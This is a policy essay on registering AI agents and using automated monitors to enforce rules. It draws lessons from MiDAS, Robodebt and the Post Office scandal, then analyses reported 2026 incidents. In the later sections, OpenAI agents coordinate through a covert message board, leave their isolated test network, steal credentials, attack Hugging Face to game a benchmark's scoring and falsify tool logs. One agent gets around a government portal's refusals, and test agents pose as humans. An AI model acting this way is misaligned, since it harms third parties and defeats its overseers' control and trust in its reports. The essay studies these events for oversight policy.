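| Sanction | Effect | Who suffers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one instance's credential | Services refuse that instance | One user, who loses the task in progress |
| Suspend a whole system | Services refuse every instance of it | All of the system's customers |
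| Fine the owner | The owner pays, and the agent keeps running | The owner, who can get the money back on appeal |
| Bar the owner from registering | Services refuse all the owner's agents | The owner's whole business |

A court can order a refund of a wrongful fine, but nobody can restore the customers a shop lost while its agent was offline. If the agent normally takes €4,000 of orders a day, suspending it for the usual reply period of ten working days could cost the shop €40,000 in sales.

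Google's treatment of a San Francisco father shows how long a wrong revocation can last. In 2021 he photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, phone number and years of photographs. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022. He could still open an account with another company, but he couldn't have done so if every service had honoured the same revocation.

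A register therefore needs a way to reverse mistakes. Services should learn of a reinstatement as quickly as they learned of the revocation, and the agent's history should show that the authority withdrew the accusation.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. MiDAS compared employers' records with people's claims and applied fixed rules to any discrepancy, without using a language model.

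According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job would wrongly appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight for which she had truthfully reported no income. MiDAS then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Justia, 2023).

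The penalties could be four times the disputed amount, and the state collected them by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Government Technology reported that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

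A state review of 22,427 cases found that 93% of the automatic fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 of these it reviewed. Findings were evidently wrong less often when staff had some involvement, but errors were still common.

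The spreading of wages caused 72% of those reversals. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, which suggests that a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline was a poor way to hear people's side. By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, and it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Michigan kept using MiDAS to find suspicious cases, but only trained staff could decide that someone had committed fraud.

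### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, its Robodebt scheme took the annual income the tax office had on record for a welfare recipient, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the government demanded money back. Many recipients had casual or seasonal jobs, so their real income varied from fortnight to fortnight. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

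In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone could not establish a debt. It had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that government lawyers had warned about it as early as 2014. The software had worked as officials intended, so testing it for bugs would not have prevented the harm.

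### Why speed cameras work better

Britain has used evidence from speed cameras to fine drivers since the early 1990s. A camera photographs the number plate, and the police must normally send a notice to the car's registered keeper within 14 days. The keeper has 28 days to name the driver. The driver can accept a standard penalty, usually £100 and three points on the licence, or contest the charge in court. Many cameras photograph the car twice, a fixed time apart, as it crosses lines painted on the road, so a person can calculate the speed without relying on the radar.

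A 2010 review of 35 studies found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near speed cameras, though the studies were of moderate quality at best.

A speed camera directly measures what the law limits, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt inferred weekly or fortnightly income from an average. That inference failed for people whose income had changed, who were also the people most likely to claim benefits. A driver caught by a camera can check the evidence, and her fine is small compared with a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. If she contests the fine, the prosecution has to prove its case.

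Cameras still need supervision. In 2012, a Baltimore camera ticketed a car that the city's own video showed was stopped at a red light. An audit estimated that more than 10% of the city's camera tickets that year were wrong, and the city switched the cameras off in 2013.

Some rules for AI agents are like a speed limit, in that violations can be measured directly. If a user lets an agent spend $100 and the bank's records show that it spent $140, there is little room for dispute. Whether an agent deceived a customer is much harder to determine, and a monitor's score for deception is more like the income MiDAS inferred than a measured speed.

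### The case for acting automatically

In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. AI agents could do damage just as quickly. If an agent sends ten fraudulent payments a minute and a reviewer takes an hour to reach the case, 600 payments go out before the review starts. Marino and Lane argue that automated compliance could often stop a violation before it harms anyone.

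Automatic penalties would also repeat mistakes, as Michigan's did, and would do so as quickly as an agent can commit fraud. They would give people a new way to attack competitors, for example by sending a rival's agent messages that make it look fraudulent. Requiring a person to press a button first would not make the penalties much fairer, because a reviewer who must clear hundreds of alerts a day will tend to agree with the monitor.

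A sensible compromise is to let software pause an agent briefly and leave any punishment to people. Similarly, American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, without first deciding who is to blame.

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *h* the harm that a pause prevents if it is, and *c* the cost of pausing a lawful agent. The pause is worthwhile on average when

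*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*

When breaches are rare, only 9% of a fairly accurate monitor's alarms may be right. A pause is then justified only if the harm it would prevent is at least ten times the harm a needless pause would cause. If 90% of alarms are right, the harm prevented only has to be more than a ninth of the harm from a needless pause. A bank could reasonably hold a €200,000 transfer for an hour on a weak alert, but the same alert would not justify stopping an agent that orders groceries.

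EU product rules already let an authority act before hearing the company in urgent cases, provided it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure. American courts also accept a hearing after the action in some emergencies.

The pause should cover as little as possible, such as one instance's payments instead of every product built on the same model. It should also end automatically unless a person extends it. Otherwise, an overloaded authority could keep a lawful agent offline for weeks. If reviewers fall behind, though, dangerous agents would start running again, so the authority should then hire more reviewers or pause agents only on stronger alerts. It should also publish how often reviewers overturn the monitor's alerts. If Michigan had carefully checked 50 random fraud findings in the first month, an error rate anywhere near 93% would have been obvious.

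### Who pays when the monitor is wrong

Compensation can take a long time even when everyone agrees that the computer was wrong. Michigan Public (2022) reports that Michigan fought a class action over MiDAS until 2022, when the state's supreme court ruled that the claimants could receive money. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. The state's unemployment agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that an earlier ruling limited who could claim.

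Some of the accused also sued two contractors that had helped develop and deploy MiDAS. In 2019, an appeals court let due-process claims against state officials go ahead, according to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*.

If a private bank wrongly blocks a company's agent, the company would first have to check its contract, which may exclude compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, would not help it much, because they let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a company's lost sales.

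The party that chooses the monitor's threshold should bear at least part of the cost of false alarms. If a bank must compensate fraud victims but owes nothing to customers it wrongly blocks, it will set the threshold too low. American law creates a similar incentive by protecting banks from lawsuits over the suspicious transactions they report to the government, which encourages unnecessary reports as well as honest ones. Full liability for every wrong alert, however, would make banks reluctant to pause any transaction. A reasonable compromise is to excuse a short pause made in good faith but make the bank pay for delays after the customer has supplied evidence.

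### What an AI's finding proves

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the danger of courts trusting a computer too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the accused could not get the records that might have provided that evidence. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

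Courts should distinguish a monitor's conclusion from the records behind it. A bank's record of a payment is direct evidence that the payment happened, while a language model's judgment that the payment was fraudulent is closer to an expert's opinion. The other side should be able to challenge that judgment as it would an expert's, and to do so it needs to know the monitor's version, its instructions and its error rates on similar cases. In August 2025, the US federal courts' rule-makers published a draft rule that would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to certain machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert.

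A genuine identifier is also only part of the proof, since an attacker may have stolen the key or hijacked the agent.

### Watching users through their agents

The reviewer checking whether the dental agent disclosed that it was an AI may have to listen to a patient describe his symptoms. A monitor for a personal assistant would have access to far more of the user's private life. If the law required such monitors everywhere, the state could learn about users without searching their homes or phones.

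Existing law puts some limits on mandatory monitoring. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids authorities to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, though it is unclear which providers of AI agents count as intermediaries. American law requires online services to report child abuse material when they become aware of it, but Congress chose not to require them to search for it. If the law did require searches, courts might treat the companies as government agents and apply the constitutional limits on searches.

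A law on AI monitors could keep the monitoring at the provider and let officials see only the flagged action and the few messages needed to understand it. Officials would need a warrant to see the rest of the user's history. This would slow some investigations, but it would stop officials from using a missing disclosure on one call as a reason to read everything a person had told an assistant.

### The 2026 rules on AI auditors

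In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on which people and firms may audit AI developers and their systems. These auditors may themselves use AI monitors.

From 1 January 2029, California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Each auditor gets a unique registration number, which California does not yet give AI agents. Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the company during an audit, and they must keep their evidence for ten years. They must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, which would presumably cover a firm that advertises an AI monitor. The state must give an auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision before removing it from the register. An AI agent's owner should get the same notice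 and chance to respond before a permanent revocation.

A second California law requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so passing one doesn't by itself protect a developer from liability.

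The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and the Act's other requirements. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

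According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. But the developer may remove trade secrets and security details before giving the state a copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspects important findings are missing may have to go to court to get them.

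Independence is also difficult to define when only the developer can supply the means to check its system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. California's registration law would bar an auditor from any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The state will have to decide whether accepting free credits creates such a relationship. The law doesn't address whether an auditor may rely on a model closely related to those it is investigating.

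## What identifiers and monitors did in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents interfered with outside systems and people without being asked to, so the proposals for mandatory identifiers and AI monitors can be compared with real cases. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, and other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents used fake identities with a real software maintainer. No law required these agents to carry a registered identifier, so any claim about what one would have changed is an inference.

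### Who traced the Hugging Face attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it on a network that is supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards off to measure a model's full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

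Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents wanted a pass mark anyway, and hoped that Hugging Face's files would reveal how the test was scored.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face.

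On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When OpenAI called, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. This evidence linked the two investigations, nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

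### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had noticed related behaviour well before the attack. In late May, staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security software raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym test, where agents were again exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

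On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator rights over the internal service that the agents were misusing. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

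The June alert was correct, so a more accurate monitor would have helped only if it also changed the decision that followed. OpenAI has since changed the default, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

Several monitors that OpenAI uses in its products were not running. The agents had no classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests and no "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had monitored agents' written reasoning mostly in its internal coding work, not in its research tests.

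OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI reached both conclusions after it knew what to look for, and its agreement with the outside investigators left the effectiveness of safeguards out of their review. The claim about the reasoning monitor is still plausible, because the agents were open about what they were doing. One called the message board "a covert mailbox among agents". A model that writes as little reasoning as Astra does might have given the monitor less to read.

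The records of the agents' actions were less dependable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had falsified the record of what a tool did. These cases were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the logs. Either way, auditors have another reason to compare an agent's log with the records of the service it used.

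### Whether any agent reported the others

OpenAI traces its alerts to security software, an outage and its own staff, and none to a report from an agent. Probably no agent reported the others, though it isn't clear that they had anyone to tell. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but staying out did not warn Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help their peers.

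The agents policed one another for their own purposes. They developed conventions for claiming work, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. One complained that somebody reckless or malicious had changed shared files, and wanted to post a veto on the board. This is close to the mutual supervision that Brin hopes for, but because the agents shared a goal, they enforced their project's rules and ignored OpenAI's.

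Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI to investigate the attack afterwards. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, although Sol had taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another Sol agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

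Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either had lied. A second check by the same model repeated the leniency of the first, which fits what researchers have found about correlated failure. But the investigators say that people could not have examined this much material in the time they had.

### Whether an identifier would have led to OpenAI sooner

The agents invented their own identifiers, using handles such as PHASEONE10841. Wijk and colleagues could trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it with OpenAI's transcripts. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

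The signatures made it easier to coordinate an attack, but they were useless to Hugging Face because the message board was inside OpenAI and the keys did not identify a person.

OpenAI had given many of its agents a shared credential for the internal service, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what. Separate credentials would probably have made the June and July investigations quicker, and OpenAI could have issued them without a public register.

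A registered identifier on every request would have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI by 13 July at the latest, a week before the two companies made the connection. OpenAI could then have explained what the agents were trying to do, which was difficult to judge from outside. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

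Agents that were evading OpenAI's controls had no reason to present an identifier. They used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which would have led an investigator to innocent users first. OpenAI could add identifiers automatically as requests leave its network, but the agents also relayed traffic through a computer rented by another company's customer, so to Hugging Face the requests would have appeared to come from that computer. The agents might also have stolen the key used to sign identifiers, since they stole a signing key from OpenAI's internal service on 13 July.

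Some requests could be traced to their source without an AI ID. On 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. An AI ID would also have identified the particular instance, but the server's name was enough to identify the company. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, but took three more days to link the agents to OpenAI. A register that listed a security contact for each deployer might have prompted Hugging Face to send its evidence sooner.

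Refusing unidentified traffic would probably have slowed the agents without stopping them. The rejections on 10 July delayed some of them, and they started looking for workarounds. A stricter rule would also have blocked the many ordinary programs that download files from Hugging Face, and agents with a valid user's credentials might have passed anyway. Tying each credential to a key that only its owner holds, as the IETF draft on OAuth tokens proposes, would have been more useful, because the agents could not then have used the credentials they found on public web pages.

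### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, and the agent went to a website where Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site refused the agent some information, and the agent found a way around this. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent had read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file on the server.

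Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems failed to detect the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the official investigation to find out why. OpenAI found the intrusion when the Hugging Face attack led it to review its agents' past behaviour.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
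| First unauthorised access | 11 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after 55 days |
| OpenAI tells the victim | The same day | 10 September, 29 days later |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

The dates of the intrusion and its discovery vary slightly between accounts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. It says OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, while TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

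OpenAI's warning then went to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Attribution was easy once OpenAI found the intrusion, because it was looking at its own agent's records. An identifier could have saved time only by helping the Australians notice the intrusion, and it was more likely to do that here than at Hugging Face. The agent began with routine requests, so a system that attached an ID to its normal traffic could have identified it before it did anything wrong. The website's log would then have contained OpenAI's name next to a series of refusals. That would have helped only if somebody had read the log or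 the site had automatically notified OpenAI.

Refusing unidentified visitors would have made little difference, since the site would have admitted an agent with a valid OpenAI identifier. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age, the agent needed no private account or password to exploit the flaw. Fixing the flaw would have protected the site from both agents and people.

A runtime monitor at OpenAI had a better chance of preventing the intrusion. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The delay suggests either that no monitor was checking the agent or that staff did not act on an alert. Albanese said the site had clearly been telling the agent "no". A simple program could count such refusals and pause an agent that kept trying, and a language model could then judge whether the agent's next step was an attempt to get around them.

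Neither an identifier nor a better monitor would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and notification, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and whose agent had done it. The 72-hour limit in Illinois's law on AI developers covers only critical safety incidents, so it probably would not apply to an intrusion this minor. If a similar limit had applied from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier. The government would also need to provide an address for urgent reports, because a register of AI companies would only help victims contact the companies.

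### Fake identities in the UK tests

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later described the incidents at the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The agents' use of fake identities raises a different problem for registration. An agent that pretends to be a person will not present an AI identifier, and a missing identifier would not have made the maintainer suspicious, because volunteers who maintain public software often work with people they know only by a username.

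A website that hosts software projects could require an AI ID from agents and proof of personhood from everyone else. This might have exposed the fake identities, but every human volunteer would also have had to pass a check. If the site required proof only for sensitive steps, such as gaining permission to change a widely used program, agents could still use false names in ordinary messages.

If the maintainer had complained, an identifier that the testers attached to all outgoing messages could have shown that the messages came from the institute. The agents could not have opted out as long as their messages passed through the testers' systems. But testers who can attach an identifier to every message can also block those messages.

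A monitor in the same place would only have had to flag messages in which the sender claimed to be a person. The maintainer could not tell whether a name was invented, but the testers knew that every sender was an AI, so any such claim was false. Someone at the institute could have read the flagged messages before they went out.
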